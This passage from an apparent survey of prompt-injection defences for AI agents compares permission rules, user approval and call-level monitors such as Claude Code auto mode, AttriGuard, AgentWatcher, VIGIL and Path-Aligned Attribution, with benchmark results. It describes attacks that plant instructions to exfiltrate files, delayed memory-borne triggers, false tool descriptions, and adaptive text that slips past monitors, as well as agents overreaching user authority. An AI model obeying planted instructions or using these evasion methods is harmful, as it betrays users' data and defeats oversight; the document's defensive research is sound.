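Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack. The office assistant has all three, since it can search the user's files, read the supplier's message and send mail.

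It can be hard to tell whether an agent can communicate externally. Willison notes that an agent can leak data by loading an image or offering the user a link. In the office example, a calendar invitation would also carry information to any outside guest, so removing only the mail tool might not prevent leaks.

The trifecta concerns data theft, but an attacker can also do harm without stealing anything, as when a calendar invitation led Gemini to open a user's windows. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers more of these cases. It says that an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within a session:

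- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval, unless it can start a new session with a fresh context.

These rules are easy to understand and don't depend on detecting attacks, but they are very broad. Creating a calendar event changes something, so under the Rule of Two even the harmless summary and calendar task would need supervision. Applying the rule to each session separately also only works if a new session starts clean, and an agent with memory may carry the attacker's instruction into it. Each session may then look acceptable on its own unless the software counts tainted memories as untrustworthy input.

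### Asking the user to approve

When the rules don't determine whether a call is allowed, the usual approach is to ask the user to confirm it. This can also catch a delayed attack, since a user who has just said "thank you" may well find a request to email a contract odd.

Confirmation works only if people read what they approve. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, and Tallam and Miller describe users who approve warnings by reflex. Neither paper measures how often this happens with agents.

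Shi and colleagues found that Progent's attack success rate on AgentDojo was 1.0% when every expansion was approved automatically and 0% when a careful reviewer checked both the expansions and the first policy. The reviewer followed the researchers' assumptions, such as never allowing payments to unrestricted recipients, so the 0% result shows what a good reviewer could achieve rather than what ordinary users do. The gap was small partly because the policy-writing model rarely requested harmful expansions. Approving everything would be much more dangerous with a model that was easier to fool.

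Asking users for approval less often should help. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, because the rest kept or narrowed the agent's permissions. Tallam and Miller propose three levels: a basic check for read-only actions, a light confirmation for changes within the user's own environment, and strict approval for irreversible or external actions such as payments. They don't test these levels on users.

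The request also has to be accurate, and in Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents it wasn't. A program can avoid part of this problem by showing the actual recipient, file and source labels instead of the model's description of the call.

### Lost utility and tasks that depend on retrieved data

The main objection to strict limits is that they stop useful work. Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o show how much useful work is lost for each kind of task. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads.

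| AgentDojo environment | Utility, no defence | Utility, simple taint tracking | Utility, FIDES | Tasks that depend on retrieved data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 84% for the undefended agent and 42% for simple tracking. FIDES did worse than simple tracking in the travel environment because the policy allowed many travel tools to use untrusted data anyway, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

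Better models reduce this loss. With OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in its original evaluation. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate of those two models by less than one further point.

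A better model can't remove the whole loss, because some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES often blocked these tasks by design, since the file was untrusted and a payment was a consequential action. Similarly, most of CaMeL's failures in the multi-agent tests occurred when a tool output showed that the agent needed another step that its program didn't include.

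Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks contain too few tasks like these and so overstate the performance of defences that keep retrieved data away from the planner. They built a benchmark around such tasks and tested eight defences. None combined trustworthiness, high utility and low delay, and some that checked the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent.

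One approach is to let the data determine which action the agent takes from a short list. For example, a user could allow an email to trigger a meeting, an out-of-office reply or nothing, and the isolated model would return one of those three options. This works for many routine jobs, but not when the user wants the agent to do whatever a document says. In that case, the user has to trust the document or approve the actions.

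### Who writes the rules

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They recommend putting common rules, such as allowing sharing only within the company, in shared modules. CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns, because the privileged model must write code to handle the output before seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a small job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

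Progent reduces the work by having a language model write the rules for each task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes hand-written policies as error-prone but warns that a model may loosen a policy after reading an attacker's text. Progent's solver catches this if someone then reviews the request. But the solver only compares the new policy with the old one, so it can't detect that the first policy was too broad. A vague request such as "deal with my inbox" may therefore give the agent dangerous permissions from the start.

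Even a perfect policy allows some harm, because an attacker can misuse the calls that a task needs. Shi and colleagues excluded two of AgentDojo's attack goals from their tests for this reason. In both, the attacker persuades a travel agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel, and no rule about tools or recipients can distinguish the two bookings. The meeting that moves from Tuesday to Thursday is the same kind of problem. Catching it would require comparing the call with what the user wanted and what the team lead actually wrote.

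## Checking each tool call before it runs

A call-level monitor examines a proposed tool call together with some of the conversation that led to it, then allows or blocks the call. Unlike a fixed permission rule, it can account for what the user wanted this time. For example, a rule might let the office assistant email the supplier, but a monitor could detect that the user never asked the assistant to send the contract.

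Liu and colleagues define the fullest version of a monitor's input. Just before consequential action number $j$, the monitor receives

$$U_j = \langle I, P_j, b_j \rangle$$

Here $I$ is the initial context, including the user's request and the available tools, $P_j$ is the record of earlier messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and $b_j$ is the pending action with its full arguments. The monitor returns PASS or BLOCK without access to the action's result. An action is consequential if it sends information out, changes state that persists after the run or delivers a result. In the office example, the monitor would skip the five message reads and check the three calendar entries, the summary and any email.

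Many monitors receive less than this, and what they leave out affects which attacks they miss.

### Where the check sits

The program that runs the tools should check each call, because it has the exact arguments and can stop the call before it has any effect. If the agent had to request the check, an attacker who controlled the agent's next step could make it skip the request. Checking in the program also covers delayed attacks, because the harmful call must pass through the check no matter how long ago the agent read the attacker's text.

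This protection fails if dangerous calls can bypass the check. Claude Code has a monitor called auto mode, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several such gaps. Many users had set broad permission rules, such as allowing any Python command, which would have let the agent run almost anything unchecked. Auto mode suspends such rules. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor checks what the script does as well as the command that starts it.

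Sub-agents create another gap because they receive the lead agent's instructions as if they were user requests, so every task looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks each task when the lead agent delegates it and reviews the sub-agent's actions once the sub-agent finishes. If that review finds a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the results but still passes them on.

### Comparing the call with the user's request

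The most direct method is to have a language model judge whether a call serves the user's request. Task Shield, which Lee, Kim and Lee tested, works this way. Auto mode is a deployed monitor of the same general kind:

1. Permission rules allow read-only tools and edits inside the project without a check by the monitor.
2. For other calls, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes tool outputs and the agent's own explanations.
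3. A fast first stage, with instructions to favour blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer.
4. If the first stage flags the call, a second stage reasons about the same input before deciding.
5. If auto mode blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program turns to the user.

Removing tool outputs keeps the attacker's text away from the classifier, and removing the agent's explanations stops a hijacked agent from using them to justify its own call. When Anthropic included both, the classifier was worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. Given only the tool calls, it caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked things the user had plainly requested.

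| What Anthropic measured | Sample | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, real internal use | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, real sessions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed, synthetic attempts | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 overreaching actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The same mistake could help a delayed attack, since the attack's trigger may be a reply that looks like approval.

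Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later compared auto mode with human approval. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is direct evidence of confirmation fatigue. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but this is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference from auto mode.

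The company also commissioned a prompt injection test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. This is weak evidence for the monitor, though, because only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded with permission checks off. The results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative about monitoring. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's monitor, Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

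An outside test of auto mode, covering 253 actions by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found far more errors. A summary of the test on besthub.dev, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that auto mode missed 81.0% of actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of acceptable ones. Even among actions that should reach the classifier, the miss rate was 70.3%. This second-hand account is weaker evidence than the study itself, but the gap between 17% and 81% suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on which actions a test includes.

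### Running the agent again with one input changed

A monitor can also test what caused a call. AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues built, checks whether the agent would still make the call if the outside text had less power to direct it. Let $p_t(c)$ be the probability that the agent makes call $c$ at step $t$, and $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ the probability when the tool outputs provide facts but no direction. The researchers define the control effect of the outputs as

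$$CE_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

Suppose the assistant would search for the contract in 60% of runs after reading the supplier's message, but in only 1% after reading a neutral version. The control effect is $\ln(0.60/0.01)$, or about 4.1. If the chance of creating the supplier's calendar event falls only from 95% to 90%, its control effect is about 0.05. Commercial models usually don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard estimates the effect with a second run:

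1. The agent proposes a call in the normal way.
2. Another language model rewrites the tool outputs. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports of what the text says. A stronger setting also weakens the reasons that the text gives for an action.
3. The agent chooses its next step again, with the same earlier actions but the rewritten outputs.
4. If the second run contains the same call, the original call goes ahead. If it has the same tool but different arguments, a language model decides whether the call still fits the user's task.
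5. Otherwise the program blocks the call and returns a warning to the agent.

In the office example, the check could work like this:

| | Immediate attack | Delayed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier actions | Read messages 1 to 3 | Read five messages, create three events, write the summary |
| Latest input | Message 3 | The user says thank you |
| Proposed call | Search files for the contract | Search files for the contract |
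| Message 3 after rewriting | The supplier wants the contract | The supplier wants the contract after the user replies |
| Next step in the second run | Read message 4 | Acknowledge the thanks |
| Decision | Block | Block |

AttriGuard can miss a delayed attack if the assistant's summary repeats the planted condition, as Gemini's did in Rehberger's memory attack. AttriGuard rewrites tool outputs but leaves the agent's earlier actions, including what it wrote, unchanged. The condition would therefore remain in the second run, and the agent might search for the contract again, which would let the call pass the check. A malicious tool description would also affect both runs.

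According to Liu and colleagues, MELON, a defence from 2025, instead masks the user's input and runs the agent again. If the same call still appears, the tool outputs probably caused it. This makes sense for an immediate attack, but a delayed instruction needs the user's reply as its trigger. If MELON masks that reply, the harmful call may disappear from the second run and look as though it depended on the user.

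The table gives He and colleagues' results on AgentDojo, averaged over four kinds of fixed attack, none of them delayed. They measured the times under only one of those attacks.

| Model | Defence | Attack success | Utility without attacks | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 16.9% | 57.6% | 11.5 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 0.3% | 54.4% | 16.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 0.0% | 67.4% | 32.4 s |
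| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 15.5% | 59.8% | 14.2 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON | 10.5% | 54.4% | 29.5 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 0.0% | 54.4% | 41.2 s |

AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in these tests, but it roughly tripled the time per task and, on Llama, doubled the agent's token use. The higher utility on Gemini may come from chance or from an extra instruction AttriGuard gives the agent about grouping its calls. It probably doesn't come from blocking calls.

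He et al. report utility but no false-positive rate for individual calls. Long tasks seem to cause the most false alarms, because every legitimate call has to pass its own second run. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can need up to 18 calls, utility with Llama fell by roughly 20%.

In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded with the mildest rewriting setting and none with the default. He and colleagues also tried having the agent work only from the rewritten text, without an original run. This also stopped every attack, but it lowered utility from the normal design's 70.6% to 61.8%, because rewriting can remove details the agent needs.

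### Tracing a call and judging it by rules

A second run doesn't identify the text responsible for a call. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, look for that text directly. Their system works in two stages:

1. A small language model processes the user's task, the retrieved text and the proposed action. AgentWatcher uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each part of the text influences its processing of the action, to select three passages of about 210 tokens each.
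2. A second small model reads those passages, the user's task and the proposed action. It judges whether the passages contain an injection according to a written list of rules, and gives a short reason.

If the second model finds an injection, AgentWatcher can stop the agent and warn the user. The researchers tested it on several benchmarks with older models:

| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentWatcher | Utility, no defence | Utility, AgentWatcher |
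|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 22% | 0–1% | 73% | 71% |
| InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 8B | 24–28% | 1–4% | Not measured | Not measured |
| WASP, GPT-4o | 31% | 2% | 99% | 99% |

The ranges cover two versions of each attack. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, GPT-4o with AgentWatcher completed 48.3% of ordinary tasks, and no attacks succeeded.

Tracing contributed little to the AgentDojo result. When the second model read the whole context instead of selected passages, attack success was still 0% to 1% and utility was 70%. Tracing should help more when the context is long. On a set of long code-completion tasks, it lowered the success rate of a direct attack from 10% to 3%.

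AgentWatcher's rules can be too strict or too lenient. In one AgentDyn task, the user wanted a pencil set, and an email from Alice asked for a light bulb. AgentWatcher flagged this harmless email as an injection. Another rule exempts instructions from a source the user named. The office assistant's user asked for a summary of five messages, including one from the supplier, so this rule could exempt the supplier's instruction. Developers can change the rules, but the new rules would need to distinguish a request to read a message from permission to obey it.

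Each check took an average of 8.2 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest checking only high-risk actions, such as running shell commands.

### Verifying a step before committing to it

The methods so far judge a call that the agent has already chosen. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, combine the check with planning, so that the agent can look for another route when the verifier rejects a step:

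1. A language model turns the user's request into an outline of the task and a set of limits. For a travel request, it might allow payments to businesses but not transfers to individuals.
2. Another component rewrites tool descriptions and outputs to remove commands and false urgency.
3. The agent proposes several possible sequences of calls without running them.
4. A verifier checks whether each sequence stays within the limits and is necessary for the user's request.
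5. The agent runs an approved sequence. If the verifier rejects a sequence, the agent tries another.

The system also stores approved sequences, so the average number of checks falls as the agent handles more tasks. A stored approval would be unsafe if a tool changed afterwards, as in a rug pull.

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called SIREN, with 959 attacks delivered through tool descriptions, results and error messages. They also used 949 AgentDojo attacks that put instructions in ordinary data, such as emails. The table gives attack success rates without a defence and with VIGIL.

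| Attack | Qwen3-max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| False rule in a tool description | 88.5% → 16.1% | 64.9% → 23.0% |
| False prerequisite for another tool | 71.2% → 1.1% | 69.6% → 1.6% |
| Description that makes a malicious tool look better | 65.4% → 24.0% | 54.2% → 38.0% |
| Instruction in a tool's result | 75.4% → 0.0% | 56.6% → 0.0% |
| False error message | 67.3% → 3.3% | 48.7% → 2.7% |
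| All 959 tool attacks | 73.8% → 8.1% | 58.9% → 12.0% |
| Instructions in ordinary data | 38.9% → 0.3% | 16.7% → 0.2% |

VIGIL did worst when a malicious tool looked better than the legitimate one. The agent has a plausible reason to choose such a tool, and its description may contain no command to remove. MELON did well on ordinary data but let 36.7% of the tool attacks succeed on Qwen3-max and 32.6% on Gemini.

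The verifier was essential for blocking attacks, as 45.1% of tool attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded without it. Being able to try several routes mattered more for completing tasks. With VIGIL, the agent completed the user's task and avoided the attack in 27.5% of attacked runs, compared with 9.1% when it could follow only one route.

VIGIL's effect on utility depends on the model. Without attacks, it reduced the share of completed tasks from 79.6% to 74.5% on Qwen3-max and from 65.3% to 40.8% on Gemini. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop on Gemini to a cautious verifier. They also acknowledge that limits set at the start may not suit tasks whose later goals emerge from retrieved data.

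### Reviewing actions in long tasks

*Blocking at the Boundary*, published in October 2026, tests how well reviewing an agent's actions before they run works against attacks that develop over several steps. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex on tasks such as reconciling refunds, reviewing code and checking system logs. They first recorded 320 harmless runs of each agent. For each attack, a language model studied one complete harmless run, chose a harmful goal and wrote text to plant in one kind of source, such as a file, a tool output or memory. The researchers then left that text unchanged and let the agent repeat the task without further interference.

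The researchers kept only successful attacks that worked through at least two connected steps and left the main task largely intact. Of the 479 attacks in the final set, 87% had three or more steps. In 81%, the agent still completed the original work, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Because the set includes only successful attacks, it can't show how often such attacks work in practice.

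An attacked run also contains ordinary actions, so the monitor has to identify which actions to block. The researchers marked an action for blocking only if the planted text caused it and it advanced the attacker's goal. The marked actions included final messages that delivered a corrupted result.

Their own monitor, Path-Aligned Attribution, separates using a source for information from letting it decide what to do:

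1. Ordinary code lists all the visible text and marks the sources that an attacker could have influenced.
2. A language model identifies what the user asked for, quoting the request.
3. The model divides the pending action into parts, such as the recipient, the amount and any claim it makes. It traces which text supplied each part and which text led the agent to choose it.
4. The model judges whether the user's request justifies that influence, whether it materially changes the action and whether other evidence contradicts it. Code checks that the quoted passages exist.
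5. The monitor blocks the action if an attacker could have influenced the source of one part, the effect on that part is unjustified and material, and the source either directs the agent without authority or conflicts with other evidence.

In the duplicate refund case, the monitor blocked the second refund because the false note claimed that the earlier refund had never arrived. That claim conflicted with a payment record that the user had told the agent to use. Copying the amount from the note would have been acceptable.

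Across all 3,112 actions, Path-Aligned Attribution with Claude Sonnet 5 as its model blocked 86% of harmful actions and 6% to 8% of harmless ones. ARGUS, the strongest alternative with that model, blocked 44% to 47% of harmful actions and 16% to 33% of harmless ones. Part of the gap arises because ARGUS doesn't judge final messages, which the scoring counted as allowed.

Results for whole runs are more useful to a developer because a single block can stop an attack. The researchers replayed each run to find the first action the monitor would have blocked. Each cell gives the results for Claude Code, then Codex.

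| Monitor and its model | Attacked runs in which the first block hit a harmful action | Harmless runs with a final result withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Path-Aligned Attribution, Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.5% / 88.7% | 7.5% / 13.8% |
| Path-Aligned Attribution, GPT-5.5 | 89.6% / 66% | 37.9% / 20.5% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% / 64% | 22.9% / 18.8% |

With GPT-5.5, the Path-Aligned Attribution monitor withheld a final result in more than a third of harmless Claude Code runs, so changing the model behind a monitor can make it much less usable. It also blocked an outside action or lasting change in 11% to 16% of eligible harmless runs with GPT-5.5, compared with 5% to 7% with Sonnet 5.

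Each check used a median of three or four model requests and 64,000 to 71,000 tokens. The runs averaged about three consequential actions, so checking one run would use roughly 200,000 tokens. On Codex, VIGIL used a median of 31 requests and about 300,000 tokens per check. It also blocked far fewer harmful calls than its good results on SIREN would suggest. Liu and colleagues used only VIGIL's allow-or-block decision, without its ability to find another route, and tailored their attacks to each task.

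Path-Aligned Attribution was weakest on code review, where it caught between 33% and 78% of harmful actions, depending on the agent and the model. It often missed them because it rated the attacker's effect as too minor to flag, or because it failed to connect a final message to a corrupted report that the agent had written earlier. In one group of office tasks, many of its apparent false alarms were arguably correct. The user had forbidden new files, but the agent's skills included instructions to create them. The monitor blocked some of these files, and the scoring counted the blocks as errors because no attacker was involved.

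The study also didn't compare the method with simply having the same model read the whole history and give one verdict, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from the method's structure and how much from more processing or better prompts. It tested the monitor on recorded runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent would recover after a block or find another way to do the harm.

### Recent steps, hostile text and similar calls

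For long tasks, Wang and colleagues suggest reducing AgentWatcher's computation by searching only recent text, but the monitor would then miss the supplier's message once enough other tool outputs had followed it.

Auto mode instead shortens its input by leaving out tool outputs but keeping the user's messages and the agent's calls. It could therefore detect, even after a long delay, that the user never asked for the contract to go to the supplier. But it can't trace where the agent got a value. If the supplier's false correction moves the planning meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, auto mode's input includes a request for calendar entries and a call that creates one, but not the team lead's message with the right date.

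A monitor that receives that message also receives the supplier's text, so an attacker can address the monitor directly. Wang and colleagues tested this on code-completion tasks. Attacks that used a false definition of injection or a claim that the text was safe to mislead AgentWatcher's second model succeeded 3% to 9% of the time. Two automated searches for text that would fool both the main model and the monitor succeeded 6% and 8% of the time, compared with 55% and 60% without a defence. These results are encouraging, but the tasks did not involve an agent calling tools. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks on their monitor, although it also reads text that an attacker can write.

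*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that defences with very low attack success rates against fixed texts can fail badly once attackers optimise against them. He and colleagues adapted that study's method for 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, giving the adaptive attacker 200 attempts per case. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 82.0% against MELON and from 0% to 6.6% against AttriGuard. With 500 attempts, it reached 90.2% against MELON but did not change against AttriGuard. The attacks on AttriGuard succeeded in only four cases, but its own designers ran the test, so an independent attacker might do better.

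Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker could simply mention that the site had more information instead of commanding the agent to visit it. The visit then looked like a reasonable part of the user's task, so the call survived the second run. A monitor that looks for unwanted actions has little to detect when the attacker's action is also a plausible way to help.

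The moved meeting is even harder to catch because the user did ask for a calendar entry. AttriGuard's rewriting preserves facts, so the false date would probably appear in both runs. Path-Aligned Attribution has a better chance of catching it because it can compare the supplier's date (Thursday) with the date in the team lead's own message (Tuesday). But if no other visible text contradicts a false claim, this method may have no grounds to block the call.

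### Monitoring combined with permission limits

Auto mode already combines the two defences. Permission rules run before the classifier, and by August 2026 Anthropic had added firmer limits for certain actions. For example, the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

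Some customers add their own limits. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Gusto sends its MCP traffic through a proxy that restricts the agent's permissions before auto mode checks a call. The proxy's rules can then block clear violations with little compute, leaving the classifier to assess calls where the decision depends on what the user meant.

These accounts describe working systems but don't measure how much each layer contributes. A controlled test would run the same attacks and ordinary tasks with permission limits alone, monitoring alone, and both together. If the monitor mostly catches calls that the permission limits would have blocked anyway, it adds overhead and false alarms for little extra protection.
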